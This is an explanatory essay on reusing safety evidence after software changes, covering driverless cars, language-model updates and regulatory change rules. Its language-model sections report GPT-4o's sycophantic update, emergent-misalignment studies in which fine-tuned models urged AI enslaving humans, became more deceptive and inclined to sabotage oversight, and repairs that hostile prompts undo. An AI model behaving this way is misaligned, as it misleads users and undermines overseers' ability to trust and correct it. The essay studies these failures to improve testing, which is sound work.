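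Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much more driving, and some deaths are then almost certain. RAND's method needs about 5 billion miles to demonstrate a death rate 20% below the human average. Over that distance, one would expect 43 deaths from the driverless cars and about 54 from average human drivers. The gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck, because a count of 43 could easily be six or seven higher or lower by chance.

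Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. According to figures in Fortune, American roads had about 70 times as many injuries as deaths in 2013, or roughly one injury for every 1.3 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well would take about 4 million miles without an injury. Waymo's own researchers have published such comparisons and report far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same cities. The results depend on choosing human drivers who face similar streets and speeds, and on estimating how many minor crashes people never report. They also can't establish the death rate, since a system could be very good at avoiding ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

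### What the assessor believed beforehand

Bayesian inference includes everything engineers knew before the cars went on the road, which RAND's calculation ignores. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for how dangerous the car might be, and updates it as the miles come in. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. The details the assessor invents can then determine the answer, especially when the record contains no deaths.

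Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere have developed a way round this called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the result using the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

Zhao and colleagues apply it to RAND's question. Suppose that an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than the average human driver. The most pessimistic assumption for the other 10% is that the car is barely worse than a human driver, since that possibility takes the most clean miles to rule out. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, the good car has a 99% chance of killing no one, and the bad car has a 47% chance. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which is just enough to reach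 95% confidence.

So with 90% prior confidence, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. With only 10% prior confidence, it rises to 476 million. Most of the final 95% confidence comes from the initial 90%, so the basis for that 90% matters a lot. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could rest on a separate safety monitor that stops the car when the learned software gets into trouble and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. This seems plausible for a truck in a closed mine, but in city traffic the dangers are harder to detect and stopping is not always safe.

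The method also requires far more miles once deaths have occurred. With 43 deaths on record and the same prior, showing a rate 20% below the human average takes 79 billion miles, about 16 times RAND's figure. This figure is partly an artefact, because the most pessimistic prior is now one in which a good car would kill about one person in a quadrillion miles, so even one death looks like proof of a bad car. The assessor could reduce the extra miles by specifying more about how safe a good car is likely to be, but would need evidence for it.

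### Letting the fleet grow

Regulators can't require hundreds of millions of miles before allowing any driving, because cars have to drive to accumulate them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without a driver, and deployment to the public. In this kind of staged approval, permission widens as evidence comes in from each narrower use.

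Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how fast such permission can safely widen. They ask how much further the fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, a distance they call the confidence horizon. This replaces the larger question of whether the car will be safe enough for its whole life.

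In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. For the remaining probability, the worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. The horizon is then a fixed multiple of past operation. The table applies to a 5% limit on the chance of any mishap.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior probability of no dangerous fault needed | Same horizon in calendar time, if the fleet grows steadily |
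|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 times the time so far |
| 1 | 82% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 |
| 100 | 95% | 9 |

A fleet with a clean record can thus double its total operation if the assessor started out 82% sure. In the last row, the assessor must have started out about 95% sure to trust a system for 100 times as long as anyone has watched it, and the record adds almost nothing.

The third column is always smaller than the first because a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so at the multiple of 5, a clean first year supports about another year and a half. If the factory doubles its output after five years, the horizon immediately drops from 7.2 years to 5.8.

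Bishop and colleagues also give an example for a new test fleet. The assessor starts 80% confident in a very low accident rate and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap during testing. Under these assumptions, the fleet may drive up to three times the car-months it has already completed without a mishap. One car drives for a month, then three cars, then nine. After these 13 car-months without a mishap, the nine cars may continue for another 39 car-months, a little over four months each. Over this short period, a very low accident rate has nearly the same effect as no fault at all, but the approximation fails once the fleet has driven far enough for even a good car to have accidents.

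A single mishap erases the confidence this method has built up. Bishop and colleagues defend that sensitivity for the early period, when a good car should have no accidents, but it makes the method unsuitable for a large fleet in normal service.

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, lost its permission in much this way. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise took its whole fleet off the road and recalled the software, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

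Pulling over after a collision is usually right, but not when a person is trapped under the car. Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles with practically no such cases, so those miles were no evidence of what the software would do in one. Tests with a dummy on a track could have provided some. The regulator acted mainly because it could no longer rely on Cruise to report its own failures, and a count of miles has little value without reliable reports. The collision rate had little to do with its response.

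### Every fix starts a new version

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo carried out the recall by sending an update to the fleet, so the cars did not have to go to a garage. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo had sent out a fix.

A car that passes a stopped school bus usually injures nobody, so the failure usually doesn't appear in comparisons of injury crashes. Encounters with stopped buses are also rare. If a car meets one every 10,000 miles, it will have only 1,000 encounters in 10 million miles. A test of how the car behaves around school buses should therefore count encounters rather than miles. People watching from the buses will notice failures sooner than people checking a crash database.

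The update reached thousands of cars that shared the same software. That is an advantage over human drivers, who have to learn from their mistakes one at a time. But once the update is installed, every car runs a version that has driven no miles, and a mistake in the update would affect the whole fleet too.

On the strictest view, every software update resets the mile count to zero. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, past use counts as evidence only if it concerns an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, find this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. Ignoring updates and adding up all the miles would be too lenient. Whether the old miles can count therefore depends on what an assessor believes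 about the change.

### How many old miles carry over

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, express the missing belief as the assessor's probability that the new system fails no more often than the old one, whatever the old one's failure rate. French railway law has long had a similar requirement that a change leave the system at least as safe as it was before.

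Zhao and colleagues put numbers on this for cars. Call the old software A and the new software B. As before, the assessor is 90% confident that A is 100 times safer than the average human driver, and A drives 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human. The assessor is also 99% confident that B is no worse than A. The most pessimistic prior that fits both beliefs has three cases:

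1. Both versions are excellent, with probability 89%.
2. Both are slightly worse than a human driver, with probability 10%.
3. A is nearly perfect, but B is slightly worse than a human driver, with probability 1%.

A's clean record cuts the weight of the second case from 0.10 to 0.047, because an unsafe A would probably have caused a death. It doesn't change the weight of the third case, in which A is safe. The first case keeps a weight of about 0.88, so confidence in B comes to 94%. B has to drive another 19 million miles without a death to reach 95%.

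The next table repeats the calculation for other degrees of confidence. (Zhao and colleagues put the 80% case at about 170 million miles, but their formula gives 177 million.)

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Death-free miles B must still drive |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 72 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |
| 10% or less | No distance is enough |

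Old miles count in full only if the assessor is certain that the change did no harm. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the driving required, and a doubt of 5% adds more than A originally needed. With 99% certainty, about 93 million clean miles by A would have been enough to approve B without any new driving. Below about 95.5% certainty, no number of miles by A would be enough, because they provide no evidence about the change.

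B needs more miles than A, even with A's record behind it, because the assessor had 90% confidence in A's own design but for B has only the claim that it is no worse. If the assessor also has 90% confidence in B's design, then by a formula in Salako and colleagues the requirement at 95% drops from 72 million miles to about 47 million. Starting again without A's record would take 69 million, so the record reduces the driving by about a third.

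The pessimism can also go too far. At 99%, once A has driven more than about 14 billion miles without a death, the formula again requires new miles from B. A clean record that long fits best with the case in which A is nearly perfect and B is bad. No sensible regulator would count a better record for A against B. The result mainly shows that the assessor has left something out, such as a belief that the successor to an excellent system is unlikely to be dreadful.

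### Grounds for believing that a change did no harm

The best argument of this kind in Salako and colleagues is about adding a safety monitor. If engineers leave the old system unchanged and add an independent device that can only trigger a safe action, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. If so, its failure rate can't be higher, whatever the old rate was. Some doubt remains, because a "safe" action can do harm, as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre did.

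Fixing a known defect is a weaker argument, since a fix can introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues recommend estimating the doubt from how often similar fixes have reduced reliability. A developer with good records of earlier updates could do this. If one update in 20 had made the cars less safe, the developer should be about 95% confident that the next one won't. By the table above, that leaves B with 72 million miles to drive.

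The estimate is likely to be worse for learned systems. Bishop and colleagues warn that trying to remove defects from them may simply make the failure rate "oscillate up and down". Retraining a car on school buses changes the same network that recognises lorries and ambulances. I know of no published figure for how often updates make driverless cars less safe, so the 99% in the example is a guess.

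Littlewood and colleagues prove that even when a new version is certainly no worse than the old one, using beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic. As an invented example, suppose that the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on one use in ten. The new one is either perfect or fails on one use in a hundred, so it is clearly no worse. Each then passes 100 tests.

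A system that fails one time in ten would almost never pass, so the old system is now nearly certain to be perfect, and its expected failure rate is about 3 in a million. A system that fails one time in a hundred passes 37% of the time, so the new system still has a 27% chance of being flawed, and its expected failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. An assessor who used the old system's prior for the new one would underestimate its expected failure rate by a factor of about 1,000. Improving a system can remove the faults that tests catch easily and leave those they tend to miss.

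For systems with modest reliability targets, a short test of the new version removes most of the doubt. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one use in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure rate for the new system is 11%. After ten successes it is 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is just above 0.1%, where it stays however many more tests the system passes. That could be good enough for a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which rarely has to act, but cars drive so many miles that they need a far lower rate.

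The same reasoning applies when the car stays the same and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that has driven in one city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The old miles do not automatically represent the new season, but if an assessor has good reason to think the car is no more likely to fail in a given situation than before, they can use the earlier record to reduce the new driving required. The argument would be much harder to make for a move from summer to winter.

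### Failures that come in clusters

All these calculations assume that one mile's outcome doesn't affect the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a car to make a series of mistakes. A software error can also corrupt the program's internal state, so that one failure makes the next more likely.

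They use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Suppose a system fails on 10% of runs overall, but its failures come in spells of about 1,000 runs. It then has about an 81% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure, because it will probably not enter a bad spell in that time. If its failures were independent, the chance would be practically zero. A fleet tested through a dry summer could likewise have no failures and still be prone to failing in snow.

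This means that in some scenarios, Salako and Zhao find, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in long spells, whereas a perfect record leaves that possibility open. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, since even a clean record will eventually lower that confidence. In some of their cases, however, assuming independence still gives a cautious answer.

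What the log records also matters. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human takes over from the software. A falling number helps a company plan its testing but does not measure the risk of a crash. Salako and Zhao need to know the order of the failures, not just the total.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that either lets the car continue or intervenes. It can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should, and the second is usually more dangerous. Their example log has 50,000 decisions with two failures of each kind. If the log records only the total of four failures, an assessor who tries to allow for the missing detail can still be dangerously optimistic.

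Even a detailed log leaves some decisions hard to judge. When the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car and the other road users would have done without it, so part of the operating record comes from a simulation. Salako and Muhammad also want each entry to include the software version and the driving conditions. Without those details, nobody can later tell which miles belong to which version of the car.

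## Language-model updates: small changes with wide effects

Like self-driving software, a language model is a learned system that its developer keeps changing, but people use it for far more kinds of work, so each change can do harm in more places. NASA ruled out major design changes while it counted Falcon 9's flights, but with a language model it is hard to tell in advance which changes are major. In 2025 and 2026, a new training signal, a wrong server setting and a two-sentence instruction each made a widely used model worse, and the developers' tests missed all three problems.

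### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such an update works. Engineers first train the model further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals affects how the model behaves.

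OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about each user, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published a few days before its fuller one, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

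OpenAI had tested the combined update before releasing it. The model did well on standard questions about maths, coding and conversation. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compared results from a small group given the new version with results from the old one. Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Managers decided to release the update on the strength of the test results, despite the unease of a few staff. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

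The A/B test could count failures as successes, which is worse than overlooking them. Users approve of flattery, and OpenAI used their approval both to train the model and to judge it. Running the test on ten times as many users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, complaints and internal data had made the problem clear. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the developer's written instructions to the model, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so counting safe uses could have protected them only if OpenAI had withheld the update from most of them during the count.

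Afterwards, OpenAI changed its release rules. It now treats problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to testing by hand, and planned an early testing phase for volunteers. It also said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, but it later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The new tests should catch another flattering model, but OpenAI still depends on staff to sense faults that nobody has thought to test for, and on managers to take their concerns seriously.

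### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

OpenAI had changed its model on purpose, but answers can also get worse when the developer intends no change. In April 2024, users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that the model file had never changed and that every server ran identical software, so the company saw nowhere that "drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

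In August 2025 Claude's answers did decline. By then Anthropic was running its models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the decline to three overlapping faults in how it served them:

- **Routing.** From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
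- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips sometimes gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and obvious errors in program code. Sonnet 4 had this fault until 2 September, and two larger models had it for about three days.
- **A compiler error.** A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one), then picks from the likeliest. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those. In late August engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem behind it. The workaround had been hiding a deeper flaw, which sometimes made the software discard the likeliest token of all. Anthropic confirmed the error in the small model Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected two others.

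Anthropic gave a share of requests only for the routing fault, and even there a single percentage is misleading. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The share of requests affected never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, the next ones in the conversation usually did too. The failures therefore came in clusters, like those in the driverless-car models, and some users were affected much more than others in August.

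Anthropic's own benchmarks did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations where something had gone wrong. The compiler error appeared or disappeared depending on the surrounding operations and even on whether debugging tools were running. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

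A rough calculation shows how hard the fault was to detect at first. Suppose a model normally gets 5% of test questions wrong, and misrouting spoils one in five of the answers it affects. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the error rate rises to 5.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would have to grade about 300,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% are misrouted, they would need about 950 of each. The one-in-five figure is invented, but with any plausible figure, an ordinary test would miss a fault this rare.

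The routing fault misdirected requests only in the live system, so no number of test questions on a separate test server would have revealed it. Anthropic has started running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a Google engineer who wondered whether the flexibility of three hardware platforms was worth the trouble. Using several platforms also complicates certification, because a good month on Amazon's cloud was weak evidence about how the same model performed on Anthropic's own servers.

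### Two sentences of instructions

In spring 2026 users complained about Claude Code again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* found three causes, none of which involved the model's weights. One was that the company had lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers, in March. Another was a bug it introduced into the tool's memory later that month. Engineers had meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back after an hour away, but the software kept deleting it every turn. Claude therefore worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

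The third cause was an instruction added to the system prompt on 16 April, which told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it. It now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually releases changes that might reduce quality.

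A 3% drop in coding performance is small and has little to do with safety, but the model had passed the original tests with the instruction in place. One user, quoted by InfoQ (2026), objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results under one system prompt and then replaced the prompt without telling anyone. The objection is stronger for a safety certificate, because other research shows that instructions can bring back harmful behaviour a model seemed to have lost.

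### Training on insecure code

Much of that research follows from an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, first released in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), a release for the study's publication in *Nature* that January, reports that the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The effect, which Betley and colleagues call emergent misalignment, also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

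*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request made clear that it was for teaching. These two controls make it unlikely that training on just any code would have had the same effect. The same flawed code had different effects depending on what the request implied about the reason for writing it.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the comparison on four models. They asked each version each of eight open-ended questions 30 times. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned, meaning consistent with the developer's intent and harmless to people.

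| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

None of the four models lost detectable accuracy on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who checked only whether the model was still as capable would have noticed nothing.

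Other kinds of bad training data can have the same effect as bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Every set of incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, while the corresponding sets of correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than blatant ones, which is a problem for developers who rely on people to screen training data. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers.

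More realistic training had milder effects. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks, although it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. Data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the retrained model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Repairs that depend on the prompt

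Wang and colleagues undid the damage from training on insecure code with only 200 harmless training examples. Such repairs may not be reliable, however. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that apparently rapid recoveries in their own experiments largely disappeared once they accounted for differences in answer length.

Some repairs work only under the instructions used in testing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dubiński and others in which models given common remedies passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes a similar weakness in a method that alters the training data. The method cut misalignment in one model from about 20% to 3%, but certain prompts could bring much of it back. Schreiber and Goldstein's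 own remedy was to stop training early, but one large model that looked safe after early stopping behaved under hostile prompts much like the fully trained, misaligned version. A good safety result therefore applies to the model's weights in combination with the instructions it was tested under.

### Why a change to the weights has no boundary

Rocket engineers can often tell which parts of a rocket a change could affect. When SpaceX removed a leaking sensor from Falcon 9's upper stage in 2024, drawings showed the pipe it sat on, the wires that left it and the software that read its data. Engineers can list the forces, heat, fluids and signals that cross each connection, and test whether any of them has changed. If none has, the rest of the rocket should work as before. Engineers sometimes overlook a connection, as Ariane 5's designers did, but investigators could trace that failure to a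 single number.

A language model's weights have no such connections to check. Fine-tuning adjusts them to make the training answers more likely, but the same weights help produce every other answer the model gives. Many developers use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. These numbers sit in layer after layer of the model, and questions about medicine and code alike pass through them, so they don't act as a self-contained part.

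Wang and colleagues found part of the reason the damage spreads so far. They used a tool that separates the activity inside GPT-4o into about two million features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active after every kind of harmful training they examined. When they strengthened it in the original model, the answers became harmful, and when they weakened it in the retrained models, the answers became less harmful. Training on insecure code seems to have strengthened a general trait of the character the model plays, which then affected its answers about money and philosophy.

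The feature sometimes showed a problem before the model's answers did. Engineers could monitor it during an update, as they monitor vibration during a test flight. But they would first have to know which of the two million features matter, and researchers found this one because they already had badly behaved models to compare with a good one.

### Most changes do little, and comparisons are cheap

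The experiments on insecure code were designed to cause harm, so they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary update goes wrong. Even deliberate attempts often fail. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models (models whose weights anyone can download) became misaligned in both training runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original 20% rate came from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

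The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that produced it, engineers could have stopped after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task but before it became significantly misaligned. Stopping early should therefore prevent many such accidents, provided someone checks the model during training.

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model behaves as badly as it could. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, whose rate of bad answers went from 13.5% to 13.7%. The training method may have had little effect on that model because of its unusual design. Versions trained on harmless answers to the same questions hardly changed. Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more vulnerable,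 but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, so nobody can yet predict from a model's description how it will react to harmful training.

Chance also affects the outcome of training. Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in one training run and not in the other, although the two runs differed only in their random numbers. A developer who repeats the same training therefore needs to test the second model separately, whereas an engineer expects two rockets built from the same drawings to perform alike. Harmless training has side effects too. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, training on secure code lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, and all four models became much less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role.

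Testing an update for large effects takes very little time and computation. Costa and Vicente needed only 240 answers from each version to detect a 51-point drop in GPT-4.1, and a computer can produce and grade that many within minutes. Engineers can also put identical questions to the old and new versions, whereas nobody can test two rocket designs on the same flight. Developers therefore have little excuse for releasing even a minor update without such a test.

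But a comparison can rule out only the faults it measures. Domingues and colleagues also tested their models on the eight questions from the original study. Training on insecure code produced an average score of 0.00 on those questions, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the researchers' own scale. Among pairs of retrained models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one kind of behaviour. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a new version fails on fewer than one task in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and a person or program must check every answer.

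### What a frozen configuration would have to fix

A frozen configuration for a language model has to cover everything that can change its answers, and the weights are only one item.

| Part | What to fix | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file, including any fine-tuning and the numerical precision | Harmful behaviour far from the subject of the training |
| Instructions | The developer's system prompt and the one written by the company using the model | A two-sentence limit on length reduced the quality of Claude's code |
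| Tools | Which tools the model can use, their versions and what they may do without permission | A model that could only draft emails gains the power to send them |
| Filters | The version and the threshold at which each one blocks a request or answer | A looser threshold lets through answers that the old one stopped |
| Serving software | Chips, compiler, routing, and settings such as how long the model reasons | All three of Anthropic's faults in 2025 |
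| Memory | What the system stores, for how long, and what it deletes | Claude Code lost the reasons for its earlier choices |

Compressing a model (storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run) should count as a change to the weights. Other items can't stay completely fixed. A search tool returns different web pages each day, and a memory fills up as people use it. For both, a provider can freeze the software and the rules but has to treat the contents as operating conditions and monitor whether they drift from those in the original record.

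The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is "major". It makes more sense to treat any change to a part in the table as potentially major until a comparison with the old version shows otherwise, and then to decide how much of the record carries over. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have legal definitions for such changes. To apply the statistics of replaced software, an assessor would also need to know how often updates make a model worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their worst cases in useful detail, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of harmless updates.

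A freeze must also allow for emergencies. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on a Sunday night in April 2025 would have violated a strict freeze, but waiting for a full review would have left hundreds of millions of people with a model that encouraged harmful impulses. A certificate could more easily allow the next day's rollback, because it restored a version that already had its own track record. Rollbacks are unusually easy with software, but a provider that wants to rely on them must keep the old weights and every other part of the old configuration ready to run.

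## Medical devices, aircraft and EU law: which changes reopen an approval

A language-model provider can mostly decide for itself whether an update is major. But a company that sells AI for reading scans or flying aircraft needs a regulator's approval, and the rules must specify which updates reopen that approval. In the United States, medical regulators let companies get certain changes approved before making them, while aviation regulators intend to examine every new version. Under the European Union's AI Act, the test is whether the developer planned the change from the start. A separate EU code lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models rely partly on the assessment of an earlier model.

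### Medical devices: approving a change before it happens

A change to a medical device on sale in the US normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under that rule alone, makers of AI devices would have to apply again for every substantial retraining or stop improving their products. The FDA proposed an alternative in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing future changes and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the device, it also authorises the plan, and the maker can later make those changes without a new submission.

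The current rules for AI are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An earlier version, reproduced by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, gives the plan three parts:

1. The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them. It includes pass marks that the maker fixes in advance, according to slides from the FDA on a similar plan for devices of all kinds.
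3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The maker of software that detects signs of a stroke on brain scans might, for example, plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The protocol could require a test on scans not used in training, and forbid release if the software missed more strokes than before on any brand. The impact assessment would cover the risk that retraining makes the software worse at analyzing images from the scanners it already handled.

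In its 2024 draft for devices of all kinds, the FDA asked that the plan include "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can test, according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, and Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some will need a new submission.

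An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with a change control plan. The software helps people with little ultrasound training take pictures of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and rating the image quality. The plan let the software's maker, Caption Health, improve the algorithms within limits the FDA had already accepted.

There seems to be little public evidence on how such devices perform after an update. In September 2025, the month after it issued the current guidance, the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Until such measurements exist, confidence in an updated device depends on the tests in its plan, which the FDA approved before the new version existed.

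A badly written plan can also let quality decline gradually. If each update may score up to one percentage point below the version it replaces, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised would prevent this.

Effects on other systems are harder to plan for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hypothetical hospital with several linked AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarms, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The maker of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its scores now mean something slightly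 different, so the ward system may set its alarms wrongly, even though nobody has changed it and each device still has a valid approval.

### Aircraft: every version needs its own evidence

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates AI that stays fixed in service ("learned AI") from AI that keeps changing as it operates ("learning AI"). A manufacturer may collect data from aircraft in service, retrain a learned system and install the new version, but it must show that each version is safe. The FAA accepts that this limits how often manufacturers can update. It says assurance methods should include "sufficient and proportional" ways of checking a revision, which could allow a lighter review of a small change.

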